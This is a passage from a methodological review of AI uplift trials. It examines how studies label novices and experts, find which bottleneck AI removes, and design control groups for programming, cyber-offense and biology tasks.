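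But the comparison gives Vessey's behavioural labels an advantage, because they came from the same sessions they were then used to explain, while the managers judged people in advance. Anyone who has a slow session also has more chances to look like a "novice". Vessey acknowledged that nobody had tried the method on other data, and called for a repeat test to see whether it would sort the same people the same way.

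The behavioural labels were also relative. Vessey ranked the programmers and split them in half, counting one borderline person as an expert to keep the groups equal. The same person could have been labelled a novice if ranked against different colleagues.

Another reason not to label people by how they did in an uplift trial is that AI can change the label. Suppose novices score 2 without AI and experts score 6. AI raises half of the novices to 6 and does nothing for anyone else, so novices gain 2 points on average. If researchers call everyone who scores below 4 a novice, the people AI helped count as experts. The remaining "novices" score 2 with or without AI, so the gain disappears. Hack The Box's tiers have this problem because they depend on teams' final ranks.

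### What wrong labels do to a result

Researchers can avoid that problem by measuring skill before anyone gets access to AI, but they will still mislabel some people. Suppose AI raises the success rate of real novices by 20 percentage points and does nothing for real experts. The table shows what a study would find on average if some members of each group belonged in the other.

| Mislabelled share of each group | Uplift among "novices" | Uplift among "experts" | Apparent difference |
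|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 points | 0 points | 20 points |
| 1 in 5 | 16 points | 4 points | 12 points |
| 3 in 8 | 12.5 points | 7.5 points | 5 points |

The last row shows the error rate of the managers' labels, assuming Vessey's behavioural labels are correct. Detecting a 5-point difference takes about 16 times as many participants as detecting a 20-point difference. So a trial may find no skill-levelling because its labels were poor.

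### Asking people how good they are

Basque and colleagues relied on participants' own labels and then checked them. Experts reported six years of experience and novices two, but Basque and colleagues acknowledge that this mainly shows participants answered consistently, since they supplied both the labels and the years. Experts also scored higher on their written explanations of the programs, averaging 4.79 out of 8, compared with 3.12 for novices.

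The paper says these scores come from sessions without AI, but they match the averages for all sessions. Across all sessions, experts averaged 5.38 and 4.21 on the two programs, and novices averaged 3.79 and 2.46.

Including the sessions with AI may not matter much for the labels. If AI helped novices more than experts, as Basque and colleagues conclude, those sessions would make the two groups look more alike than they were. A bigger limitation is that a difference between averages doesn't show that each person has the right label. The reported effect size implies that a randomly chosen expert would outscore a randomly chosen novice about 78% of the time, so the groups overlapped considerably. Basque and colleagues also warn that their experts may be experts only relative to their novices.

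Self-ratings seem to be more informative than years of experience. *Using Students as Experimental Subjects in Software Engineering Research* (Feitelson, 2015) describes a study in which Siegmund and colleagues compared questionnaire answers with performance on ten program-comprehension tasks. People's estimates of their own programming experience, from 1 to 10, had the strongest correlation with performance of any single question (0.54). Years of programming had a correlation of 0.36, and the number of courses taken had no significant correlation.

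By a standard approximation, these figures mean that if we compared pairs of people, the person with the higher self-rating would do better in about 69% of pairs, and the person with more years of programming would do better in about 62%.

Two later studies found similar results. In *Correlates of Programmer Efficacy and Their Link to Experience* (2023), people's ratings of themselves against their peers correlated with performance at 0.59, while years of programming correlated at only 0.15. In *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies* (2026), self-rated ability predicted how accurately people understood what code did, but not how fast they answered. Neither years of Java experience nor a combined programming-experience score predicted accuracy.

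*Evidence Profiles for Validity Threats in Program Comprehension Experiments* (2023) concludes that experience often affects how well people understand code, although twelve of the studies it covers concluded that it does not. One explanation, which Feitelson draws from several studies, is that experience matters a lot at first and much less after several years. If so, counting years might separate a first-year student from a third-year student but not a professional with five years of experience from one with fifteen.

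Self-ratings can fail too. Feitelson reports a study by Aranda and colleagues in which self-rated expertise barely correlated with effectiveness. Feitelson suggests that self-ratings may work well among students because classmates know how they compare with one another. Volunteers for a security trial may not know how they compare, and someone who has never attempted a penetration test can hardly know how good they would be at it.

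### Testing skill before a trial

The obvious alternative is to test programmers' skill, but researchers have rarely done so, according to *Synthesizing Research on Programmers' Mental Models of Programs, Tasks and Concepts* (2022). Of the 63 studies in that review that considered experience, only ten considered experience with the specific kind of task. Most of the measures that fitted the review's categories were indirect, such as level of education or time in a job, and none of the studies measured skill by performance on a task.

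Good tests of programming skill take a long time. Bergersen and colleagues validated one with 12 Java tasks that scores both the quality of each solution and the time it took. It lasts several hours, which is a lot to add to a trial like RAND's, where participants had eight hours for the main tasks.

A shorter test may be no better than asking programmers to rate themselves. Kleinschmager and Hanenberg tried pretests, course grades and self-ratings in two experiments with 20 and 21 students. Only the self-ratings identified a top and a bottom group whose performance differed significantly. In one experiment, students with lower programming grades did better. Feitelson concludes that self-assessment is a reasonable choice until better tests exist, but these samples are too small to show that tests in general are inferior.

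Feitelson also warns against pretests that resemble the main task. If researchers sort people by how well they solve one puzzle and then report that the better group solves more puzzles of the same kind, they have learned almost nothing about expertise.

That warning applies less to an uplift study that tests whether AI helps weaker participants more. The pretest then only has to sort people before random assignment, and a test similar to the main task will probably do that best. But participants could learn from the pretest, which would raise everyone's skill and might reduce what AI can add.

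A general programming test may also stop predicting performance once people are experienced. In a 1968 study by Sackman and colleagues, an aptitude test predicted trainees' debugging performance fairly well, but not that of professionals with an average of seven years' experience. The researchers suggested that specialised skills gradually replace general ones. A test of basic programming might therefore be useful for sorting beginners in a security trial but of little use for comparing professional testers.

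### Can students represent professionals?

"Student" and "professional" are poor substitutes for a measure of skill, because some students have worked in industry and some professionals have only just started. Students are cheap and easy to recruit, however, and Feitelson cites a survey of software-engineering experiments from 1993 to 2002 in which 87% of the experiments used them.

Students can be suitable subjects because experiments usually compare two methods, and the comparison may come out the same even if students are worse at both. In one study that Feitelson reanalyses, 36 students and 26 professionals looked for defects using three inspection techniques. The professionals found about twice as many defects, but the pattern of results across the three techniques was nearly identical in both groups.

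Students might not show how much AI helps experts, even though uplift is also a comparison, because other tools have helped some skill levels more than others, and not always the same ones. Feitelson describes an experiment in which extra notes on diagrams of a program's design mostly helped inexperienced people, because experienced ones could understand the diagrams without them. In another experiment, a different kind of diagram helped only the experienced participants, who knew how to use it.

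AI could help professionals less than students because it can supply knowledge that professionals already have. It could also help them more because they may ask better questions and notice more mistakes in the answers. A trial with only students can't show which effect is larger for professionals.

### Programming, security and AI

One scale from novice to expert is not enough for offensive cyber tasks, which draw on at least three kinds of skill: programming, security knowledge and using chatbots. A web developer may read code fluently but not know which mistakes make it unsafe. A network administrator may understand how intruders move through a system but barely be able to program. Someone with neither background may have spent two years getting chatbots to do difficult work.

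A study could reasonably call any of these people a novice. If AI helped the developer a lot and the administrator hardly at all, the average for "novices" would depend on how many of each took part. Separate measures would show the difference and might suggest what the AI was providing.

Skill with AI is the newest of the three and the hardest to hold constant. An interviewee from an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that a person who has never used generative AI would probably show little uplift, but might succeed at the same task after six months of learning to use it. Another said that researchers often confuse how well people use AI for a task now with how well they will use it in a few years. Their future skill is often what matters when deciding whether to release a model.

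Paskov and colleagues list several ways to handle differences in AI skill, each suited to different questions. Researchers can recruit only people with a certain level of AI skill, which makes the result clearer but limits whom it covers. They can train everyone first, which may tell them more about future users but less about today's. They can also use stratified randomisation, sorting participants by AI skill and randomising within each level so that practised users don't end up mostly in one group by chance. This method works for programming and security skill too. If researchers have measured skill but not stratified by it, they can still adjust for it in the analysis.

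Researchers first need a way to measure participants' skill with AI, and existing measures are crude. Basque and colleagues asked only how often people used AI for reverse engineering, not how skilfully, and Tang and colleagues' measure mixed skill with AI and skill in security. A short exercise with AI on an unrelated, harmless subject would probably separate the two skills better.

Even experience within security may be too broad a category. In *Risk Psychology & Cyber-Attack Tactics*, Kim, Carney and colleagues (2025) analysed 33 security professionals who each spent two eight-hour days attacking a simulated company network, and sorted the recorded activity into 11 types of technique, such as reconnaissance and moving between machines. Competing in the "expert" rather than the "open" division did not significantly predict the use of these techniques (p = 0.584), but scores on tests of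 reflective thinking and attitudes to risk did.

Kim and colleagues suggest that once people are reasonably skilled, habits of thought may influence their choice of technique more than experience does. However, their analysis didn't test the two explanations equally. It allowed each psychological score to have a different effect on each technique, but tested only whether experts used techniques more or less often overall, so it could have missed experts preferring quite different techniques. Everyone in the study was also at least semi-expert, so the results don't show how novices choose.

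### Standing in for attackers

The people whose uplift matters most for security will not take part in a trial. Criminals have good reasons not to identify themselves to researchers, and a study that gave them practice could do harm. Researchers therefore use stand-ins, such as students, security professionals or other specialists. Paskov and colleagues note that the stand-ins' motives, incentives and constraints differ systematically from those of real adversaries.

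It is hard to say which way these differences bias the result. An attacker may have weeks to spend on a task that a volunteer must finish in a day. Extra time could reduce uplift by letting people without AI catch up, or increase it by letting people with AI recover from bad advice. Attackers also risk prison, so they might avoid commercial AI services that keep records.

Participants' commitment is also uncertain, and professionals who volunteer are not always more committed than students. In one study that Feitelson mentions, more than 100 employees of a firm agreed to take part, but only 60 submitted results, and only 33 of those were usable. Kim and colleagues excluded 31 people because of incomplete data, nearly as many as they analysed. If the people who finish are more skilled or persistent than those who drop out, a study's "novices" may be better than the label suggests.

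University students may also differ from attackers in how they learned. Feitelson cites a 2015 survey of about 20,000 developers in which 42% described themselves as self-taught and 48% had no degree in computing. Nobody knows the corresponding figures for attackers, but a sample from university courses would miss many ordinary programmers and probably many attackers too.

Studies that use stand-ins are better for learning how AI affects a typical person than an exceptional one. Paskov and colleagues point out that policy decisions often depend on rare or adversarial behaviour. If AI would enable one novice in a thousand to carry out a serious attack, a trial that gave AI to 150 novices would have about an 86% chance of including no such person.

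Researchers can describe who took part instead of looking for a better word than "novice", which wouldn't remove these uncertainties. From a description such as "computing students with no security training who use a chatbot every week", readers can learn what the participants could already do and judge how closely they resemble the attackers the readers are worried about.

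## How can a study show which bottleneck AI removed?

AI could help more people finish a task by getting them through the installation or by helping them recover from a failed attempt. The number of finishers could be the same in both cases, so researchers who want to know which step became easier have to measure more than completion. Studies of programming, security and biology have used several kinds of measures.

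| Measure | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Final success | Whether more people finish | Where the others stopped |
| Progress by stage | Where people stopped | Why they stopped |
| Time | Whether people work faster | Which step became faster, if researchers time only the whole task |
| Scored explanation | What a person's answer gets right | Whether the person or the AI worked it out |
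| Activity log | What people did, and in what order | What they were trying to do |
| Thinking aloud | Which explanations people considered and dropped | Anything they did not say |
| Later performance without AI | What people learned | How well they would do if they kept the AI |

### Where the gain arises

Suppose 200 people try to fix a bug in a small program that draws charts. Half of them, chosen at random, can use AI. Everyone must first get the program running on their own computer (the setup stage), then find and fix the bug.

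| | Without AI | With AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who start | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| People who pass setup | 40 | 70 | +30 |
| People who finish | 20 | 28 | +8 |
| Finishers as a share of those who passed setup | 50% | 40% | −10 points |

A study that reported only final success would find an uplift of 8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −4 to +20, so it could not rule out that AI had no effect. At setup, AI raised the pass rate by 30 points, with an interval from about 17 to 43, which excludes zero. The AI group's lead appeared at setup and shrank afterwards.

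The last row compares different people, so the AI group's lower success rate doesn't show that AI made people worse at repairing the fault. The 40 people in the control group who passed setup did so unaided. The 70 in the AI group include about 40 people like them, plus about 30 who would have failed setup without AI and who probably know less about programming. If AI made no difference after setup, about 20 of the 40 stronger people would finish, as in the control group. The other eight finishers would come from the 30 weaker people, a success rate of 27%. The AI group's overall success rate would then be 40%, compared with 50% in the control group.

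Random assignment makes the two groups comparable at the start, but the people who pass setup are not necessarily comparable across groups, because AI affects who passes.

On this reading, the whole gain arises at setup. That is the simplest explanation, but the counts don't prove it, because other explanations give the same total of 28 finishers. AI might also have helped the stronger people repair the fault, so that 26 of them finished and only two of the weaker people did. Or it might have hindered the stronger people, so that 14 of them finished, along with 14 of the weaker people.

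A study can give everyone the help that AI seems to have provided, then measure how much of the uplift remains. Shen and Tamkin (2026) did roughly this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, though their aim was to remove a nuisance factor. In a pilot, 20 people had 35 minutes for two programming tasks that used an unfamiliar Python library. With AI, 90% finished both, compared with 60% without it. Screen recordings showed that several people without AI were struggling with ordinary Python, such as how to format text, rather than with the library.

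For the main experiment, Shen and Tamkin gave everyone hints about those parts of Python. All 26 people with AI then completed the second task, as did 22 of the 26 without it. The gap in completion fell from 30 percentage points in the pilot to 15, and AI no longer gave a statistically significant advantage in speed. This suggests that ordinary Python had been a bottleneck that AI removed. But the pilot was tiny and the main experiment used different people, so some of the change could be due to chance.

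### When hardly anyone finishes

A biology trial found little difference between people with and without AI in its final results, but more in the steps before them. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt five laboratory tasks. All of them could use the internet, and 77 also had AI models. The main outcome was success in three of the tasks, which four of the 77 people with AI achieved (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

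Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. Its main result is therefore evidence against a very large uplift, but provides little evidence about a moderate one.

Hong and colleagues had also set a milestone for each task in advance. These milestones came fairly late in each procedure, so they could not distinguish people who had nearly reached one from people who had barely begun. Afterwards, the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. The completion rate was higher in the AI group for 21 of these steps, all but the final step of one task.

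The 21 steps are closer to four overlapping pieces of evidence than to 21 separate ones. Anyone who completes the fifth step of a task has already completed the fourth, so an early lead tends to show up again at every later step. The same people also attempted all four tasks. Treating the steps as separate coin tosses would therefore overstate the evidence, since a result that lopsided in AI's favour would then occur only about once in 180,000 tries. Hong and colleagues also analysed each task as a whole, and put the probability that AI had helped people get further at between 81% and 96%. That is a reasonable sign of more intermediate progress, though they chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

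The analysis also can't locate a bottleneck, because it assumes that AI multiplies the odds of passing each step by the same amount. In the charting exercise, AI multiplies the odds of passing setup by 3.5 (from 40:60 to 70:30) but the odds of finishing by only about 1.6. A model with one number for both would give a value in between and hide that the lead was largest at setup. Readers need the counts for each step, which Hong and colleagues also give, to see where people stopped.

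Even those counts are hard to interpret for a single task, because participants chose which tasks to work on and one task opened only to those who had succeeded at another. The people who attempted a task with AI may therefore have differed from those who attempted it without AI, as in the charting exercise.

### Time and activity logs

Average times that leave out everyone who failed can make a helpful tool look slow. Hong and colleagues avoided this by using restricted mean survival time, which is the average time people take to succeed, up to a fixed limit. Anyone who hasn't succeeded by the limit counts as taking the whole period.

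In the earlier example of ten people, AI helped two more of them finish, which raised the average time among finishers from four hours to five. With an eight-hour limit, the restricted mean falls from 7.2 hours to 6.8, which correctly shows an improvement.

By this measure, the AI group succeeded about six days sooner in one of the laboratory tasks, but the difference was not significant in the others. Because participants worked on several tasks at once, Hong and colleagues treat the six days as a sign of general efficiency rather than as the time saved on that task.

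Activity logs can show more precisely what AI sped up. In one study, participants had to work out which materials they needed and request them. Those with AI made their first requests sooner, but asked for the right materials about as often as those without it. AI therefore seems to have helped them start this step sooner, but not get it right. Counting how many people had "requested materials" would not reveal this difference.

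The amount of AI use was much less informative. In the one task with enough successes to analyse, people who used AI more were not significantly more likely to succeed. A heavy user might be getting a lot of help or might be stuck, and the total number of words exchanged doesn't show which. Basque and colleagues had the same difficulty in their reverse-engineering trial, although they logged every click and every function that participants opened.

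Participants' impressions are a poor substitute for logs. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, even though their group was ahead at nearly every step. People without AI became more convinced that it would have helped.

### Scoring the answers

When participants work on a computer, researchers can ask them for an answer many times during a task. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices biology questions or coding tasks, with or without AI. Accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, or roughly three and a half times as high. They report that AI made novices 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio.

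Participants recorded their best guess and their confidence in it at regular intervals. On most sets of tasks, the scores of people with AI kept improving, while the scores of people without it hardly changed. Repeated guesses can therefore distinguish a head start from continuing help. RAND's novices seemed to get mainly a head start, since Aguirre and colleagues found the strongest uplift on the first questions of an attack chain. The two studies differed in too many ways for us to conclude much about biology or hacking from this contrast, but it does show that knowing when AI helped can add information that a score alone lacks.

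Zhang and colleagues also gave partial credit on questions where people had to tick every correct statement, by counting how many ticks a person would have to add or remove to reach the right answer. If B and D are correct and someone ticks B and C, the distance is two. People with AI were closer to the right answer at every check. However, someone who ticks nothing also gets a distance of two, so the same distance can reflect partial knowledge or none.

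None of these scores shows whether the novice or the AI did the thinking. AI models working alone often scored higher than novices who used them, so a novice could score well by copying the model's answers. The written explanations that Basque and colleagues scored have the same problem.

To investigate how AI had helped, Zhang and colleagues had language models review the participants' written responses without being told who had used AI. The share of responses in which the models detected "major error correction" was 37 percentage points higher among those written with AI. Based on this, Zhang and colleagues suggest that correcting errors may account for more of the improvement than explanations or finding information.

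This is weak evidence that AI helped people recover from errors. The confidence interval is wide, from about 6 to 67 points. More importantly, the responses often contained AI-written text, and an AI's step-by-step answer can include a correction that the participant never thought of. Only 12% of participants with AI said that spotting errors was its most useful contribution, while 35% chose explanations of concepts. They may have been wrong about what helped them, but their answers don't support the models' ratings.

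### Taking the AI away

Researchers can find out what people have learned by testing them again without AI. In their main experiment, Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 programmers who used Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a library for making a program do several things at once. Everyone could search the web during the two tasks, and half also had a chatbot that could write complete solutions. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI on the ideas behind the library, reading code and finding errors in it.

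The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the control group 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works. Shen and Tamkin also give the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The gap is large by either figure, and using AI did not reliably save people time in the session.

The gap was largest on the debugging questions and smallest on the code-reading questions. Shen and Tamkin did not plan this comparison, and they present it in a chart without testing whether the gaps differ from one another. The pattern does fit what happened during the tasks, where the typical person encountered one error with AI and three without it. Of the 12 people who finished both tasks without an error, only two were in the control group. Shen and Tamkin think the control group became better at debugging because it had to do more of it.

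People who used AI made fewer errors during the tasks but did worse on the debugging questions afterwards. This suggests that AI spared them the need to recover from errors and did not make them better at it. Without the questions afterwards, researchers could easily have concluded that AI improves debugging.

The quiz covered only part of debugging, though. It asked people to identify and diagnose errors, but not to repair a program, run it and deal with what went wrong next. Nobody randomly assigned the errors, and people without AI also spent more time writing code, which may have taught them as much as the errors did.

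How people used the chatbot seemed to matter as well. Four people who repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code averaged 24% on the quiz, while seven who asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors averaged 65%. But they chose these approaches themselves, and the more able programmers may have preferred to work alone. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) also cautions that the groups are small and that nobody formally tested where the loss was concentrated.

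Studies have found both losses and gains when people who used AI are later tested without it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes trials by Liu and colleagues, with 1,222 participants, in which people given AI later did worse without it than people who had never had it. The harm was concentrated among those who had asked for solutions instead of hints. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), by contrast, students who had AI while studying scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher on a test without it, and part of the gain remained a week later. Students who had studied with AI were more likely to break the rules of the first test, and the gain ranged from 0.15 to 0.27 standard deviations depending on how the researchers identified and excluded rule-breakers.

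Testing people before the AI session also helps, because it shows how much each person changed. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports an experiment where people solved logic puzzles before, during and after a phase when some could pay for AI help. Their reward rate rose by 1.95 in the group without AI and by 1.32 in the group with cheap AI. The difference is only suggestive (p < 0.10 on a one-sided test).

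A later test without AI shows only whether AI taught people a skill or did that part of the work for them. The difference matters when a model refuses a request or gives wrong advice, because users then have to rely on what they know. In a misuse study, a poor score on this test is not reassuring, because an attacker will normally keep using AI.

### Choosing which stages to test

A full attack has too many stages for a study to test them all. Aguirre and colleagues recommend measuring the bottleneck tasks, where a little uplift could lead fairly quickly to more successful attacks. The most detailed published method for finding such tasks comes from Google DeepMind.

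Rodriguez and colleagues began with more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with reports of past incidents. They selected types of attack that were common, caused serious harm and seemed likely to benefit from AI. For each stage of these attacks, they considered the resources a human attacker needs and how far AI might reduce them. They then commissioned 50 challenges aimed at the stages where a large reduction seemed possible.

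They confined some challenges to a single service or machine so that participants could not use a shortcut elsewhere to avoid the skill being tested. This also avoids the problem in the charting exercise, because everyone starts at the same point and researchers can compare the groups' success rates directly. But results from a single stage can't show how many of the people who need help there would go on to finish the whole attack.

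Rodriguez and colleagues favoured stages where they expected AI to help, so an average over their challenges would probably exaggerate AI's effect on an attack as a whole. Selecting stages this way is sensible for an early warning but not for an estimate of uplift. They also tested a model without human users. The model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, solved 12 of the 50 challenges and is now long out of date. Their list of possible measures includes the time a person takes with AI, but they report no results for people.

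The choice of stages can also go out of date. Sperisen and colleagues found that agents available in April 2026 could solve all the challenges from RAND's trial, so a stage that stopped chatbot users in 2025 may not stop them now.

### From stages to risk

Researchers also use estimates for separate stages to model overall risk. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine such models, each for one kind of attacker, target and attack. Each model combines the number of attackers, how often they try, how likely an attempt is to succeed and how much damage a success causes.

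An attacker has to pass every stage to succeed, so the model in effect multiplies the probabilities of passing each one. Murray and colleagues don't split stages with very high success rates into smaller steps, because more detail there would hardly change the result.

Murray and colleagues estimated the probabilities without running trials with people. They took the figures for attacks without AI from past incidents and expert review. For one of the nine models, they asked nine security experts how the figures would change if attackers had an AI that could solve benchmark tasks of a given difficulty. They also had language models play the part of experts so that they could cover all nine. They advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers for now.

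Data from uplift trials could improve these estimates, but only if researchers don't assume that people who pass a stage with AI's help will do as well at the next stage as people who pass without it. In the charting exercise, 40% of the control group pass setup and half of those finish. If AI raises the pass rate at setup to 70%, multiplying by the control group's one-half predicts that 35 of 100 people will finish. The actual number is 28, because the extra people who pass setup are less likely to repair the fault. Multiplication would therefore put the uplift at 15 percentage points instead of 8. Each of the nine models covers attackers of one skill level, which should reduce this error but won't remove it.

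The models also treat each stage as either passed or failed, so partial progress of the kind Hong and colleagues found would count only if it made people more likely to complete a stage.

### Schemas, debugging and error recovery

Two people can stop at the same stage of a task because one doesn't recognise a common pattern and the other can't recover from a mistake. The stage alone therefore doesn't show which difference between novices and experts held each of them back. To connect uplift with the older research on programmers, a study needs measures that distinguish these causes.

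Schemas are probably the easiest to test. Researchers can ask people to name or explain a piece of code, as Basque and colleagues did when they gave points for identifying standard algorithms. If people can still use AI when they answer, a correct answer shows that they had access to the pattern. A later test without AI can show whether they learned it.

Debugging needs separate scores for finding a fault and repairing it, because some people can get stuck on one step and some on the other. Having participants think aloud can help explain why they got stuck, as it did when Vessey's programmers stated wrong hypotheses about the sales report, though only nine of them stated any. Chatbot records contain similar clues, since people describe their problem when they ask for help. But only the AI group leaves such records, so researchers can't use them to tell whether the control group had the same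 difficulties. Basque and colleagues gave points for spotting particular weaknesses in a program, which covers part of finding a fault. Shen and Tamkin's debugging questions cover diagnosis in ordinary programming.

Error recovery is the only bottleneck that no published offensive trial appears to have isolated. To measure it, researchers have to track what people do after an attempt fails, using logs, recordings or what participants say. RAND's published findings concern which questions people completed and how quickly. Basque and colleagues did not let participants run the programs, so nobody could see an attempt fail. Yu and colleagues recorded people rescuing a stalled agent, but picked those cases as illustrations and did not compare how often people with and without AI recovered from a failure.

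Such a comparison would be difficult even with complete recordings, because AI also changes which errors people encounter. If AI prevents the easy errors, the remaining ones will be harder, and people with AI may recover from a smaller share of them even if they are no worse at recovering. Vessey, and later Gale and Sentance, partly avoided this problem in studies of ordinary programming by giving people the same planted faults. But people faced the same faults only until their first repair, because a wrong repair could add a fault that nobody else had.

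## What comparison does a trustworthy study need?

Careful measurement of each step doesn't help if the AI group and the control group differ in something besides AI, or if the groups are too small for researchers to tell an effect from chance. Researchers can guard against these problems, but most remedies for one make another worse.

In *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe the problems their 16 interviewees had met and the remedies they proposed. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* contains 33 rules, many of them adapted from medicine, psychology and other fields with a long history of trials. According to the paper, nobody has yet tested whether following these rules improves studies of AI.

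### What the control group may use

Some studies give the control group only web search or other tools without AI, while others give it human experts or alternative software. Suppose 20% of people finish a task with web search, 35% with a model anyone can download, and 38% with a company's new, unreleased model. The new model's uplift is 18 percentage points over web search but only 3 over the downloadable model.

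Both figures are correct. The first is useful to a government that wants to know how much AI could help attackers in total, and the second is useful to a company deciding whether to release the model. But if companies only compare each new model with the previous one, six releases could each add 3 points, which looks harmless, and together add 18. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees called this a "boiling frog" problem.

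Interviewees wanted researchers to agree on standard control conditions for common settings and to state which tools AI is replacing. Standard conditions would make studies easier to compare, but they would go out of date as ordinary tools changed. For example, search engines already often show an AI-written answer above the results. A study could instead have two control groups, one with web search and one with an existing model, but it would need 50% more participants.

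The guidelines also recommend giving both groups the same interface, with the AI features switched off for the control group. Otherwise a better editor could produce part of the uplift. Basque and colleagues came close to this in their reverse-engineering trial, where everyone had the same virtual computer and decompiler. This is harder with an agent, because running commands for the user is part of what it provides.

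### Keeping AI out of the control group

People in the control group of a drug trial probably can't get the drug, as one interviewee pointed out, but anyone with a web browser can find a chatbot. If people in the control group secretly use AI, uplift looks smaller than it is, which is a dangerous error in a safety study because it understates the risk.

Suppose AI raises everybody's chance of success by 18 percentage points, from an average of 20% to 38%, but 25 of the 100 people in the control group secretly use it. Suppose these 25 are the keenest, and 40% of them would have succeeded without AI.

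| How researchers handle the 25 | Control group's success rate | Estimated uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Keep them in the control group | 24.5% | 13.5 points |
| Leave them out | 13.3% | 24.7 points |

Some of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested removing people who break the rules. In this example, removing them overstates the uplift, because it takes the keenest people out of the control group but leaves equally keen people in the AI group. The guidelines therefore make the main result an intention-to-treat analysis, which compares the groups as originally assigned.

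As a check, they recommend estimating the effect on people who followed the rules. Here, dividing 13.5 points by 0.75, the share of the control group that followed the rules, gives the true effect of 18 points. The calculation works only if researchers know how many people cheated. Interviewees suggested monitoring the control group, or offering an "amnesty" after the study, when people can admit to using AI without penalty.

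Researchers can also lend participants restricted laptops or block AI sites on the network, though this makes the setting less realistic and doesn't stop anyone from using a phone. Bonuses for success may make volunteers try as hard as a real attacker would, but they also give the control group a reason to cheat.

### When people won't work without AI

Some people would rather stay out of a study than risk having to work without AI. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, had this problem when it repeated a trial with programmers.

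In the first trial, in early 2025, 16 experienced developers chose tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reanalysed the data with a method suited to so few developers and found an interval from −0.2% to +41.6%, which just includes no effect. The average also doesn't show how often AI helped, since the same data are compatible with it having helped on as few as 3% of the tasks or as many as 82%.

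METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI reduced the time returning developers needed by 18%, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new recruits, they estimate a 4% reduction, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

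However, they consider these figures unreliable. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Other developers declined to take part, and one participant finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI.

A trial can miss a large effect if developers withhold tasks from it. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand. AI cuts four of them to two hours each and makes no difference to the other six, so the total falls from 100 hours to 68. If the developer withholds those four tasks, the trial will show no saving.

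Even the tasks that developers did submit show some sign of this pattern. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) estimated a 12% speed-up on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% across all tasks. Becker and colleagues think the true speed-up is probably larger than their estimate, but regard their data as only very weak evidence of how much larger.

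A security trial could have the same problem. Testers who use agents every day might refuse to join a study that could leave them without one for eight hours, and the people who did join might be those who gain least from AI.

METR is considering several remedies. Shorter experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to accept either condition. The second trial paid $50 an hour instead of $150, which probably made the problem worse. Assigning each person to work either always or never with AI would remove the incentive to withhold particular tasks, but more people might refuse to take part, and the study would be less able to detect an effect. Giving everyone the same task also prevents withholding, but is less realistic than letting developers do their own work.

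METR has also tried methods that need no control group. METR (2026) used a language model to estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would have taken to do the work recorded in 5,305 coding-agent sessions by seven METR staff. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold. METR also surveyed 349 technical workers, who reported a median 1.4- to 2-fold change in the value of their work.

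These methods are cheaper, but they replace the control group with a guess. In the survey, METR's (2026) own staff reported smaller gains than any other subgroup, perhaps because they knew that people had misjudged their own productivity before. People also choose different tasks once they have AI, and METR warns that uplift on old tasks, uplift on new tasks and uplift in value can differ substantially. For example, someone who uses AI to build a tool in an hour that would have taken a week by hand hasn't saved a week if they would never have built it without AI.

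The newest design still assigns participants at random but gives all of them AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants spent eight hours speeding up a script for fine-tuning (training an existing AI model further). METR randomly gave them either Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or its older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast.

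Participants in this pilot never had to work without AI and couldn't hold back tasks. But the pilot can show only how much one model helps compared with another on one task. That could answer a company's question about releasing a new model, but not a government's question about the effect of AI as a whole.

### Training and model versions

Participants may not know how to get the most from a model. Luca Righetti helped run the eight-week biology trial that Hong and colleagues reported. In a post for METR (2026), he notes that 40% of participants never uploaded an image, though images might have helped the models troubleshoot experiments.

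Training would reduce this problem, but if only the AI group gets it, some of the uplift may come from the training itself, according to the guidelines. Giving the control group an equally long lesson in web search would make the comparison fairer, but it would take more of everyone's time.

The model can also change during a study. An interviewee working on a cybersecurity experiment told Paskov and colleagues that a public model had begun to refuse many more requests after an update, and that the earlier version was no longer available. If everyone in the AI group gets the update at the same time, the comparison with the control group can still be fair, but it measures the effect of a changing product. If people use different versions because they take part at different times, the result is harder to interpret.

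To keep the model from changing during the study, researchers can use a fixed version that the developer agrees to keep available until the study ends. Such agreements can be hard to negotiate. Researchers could instead download an open model and run it themselves, but the strongest models can't be downloaded.

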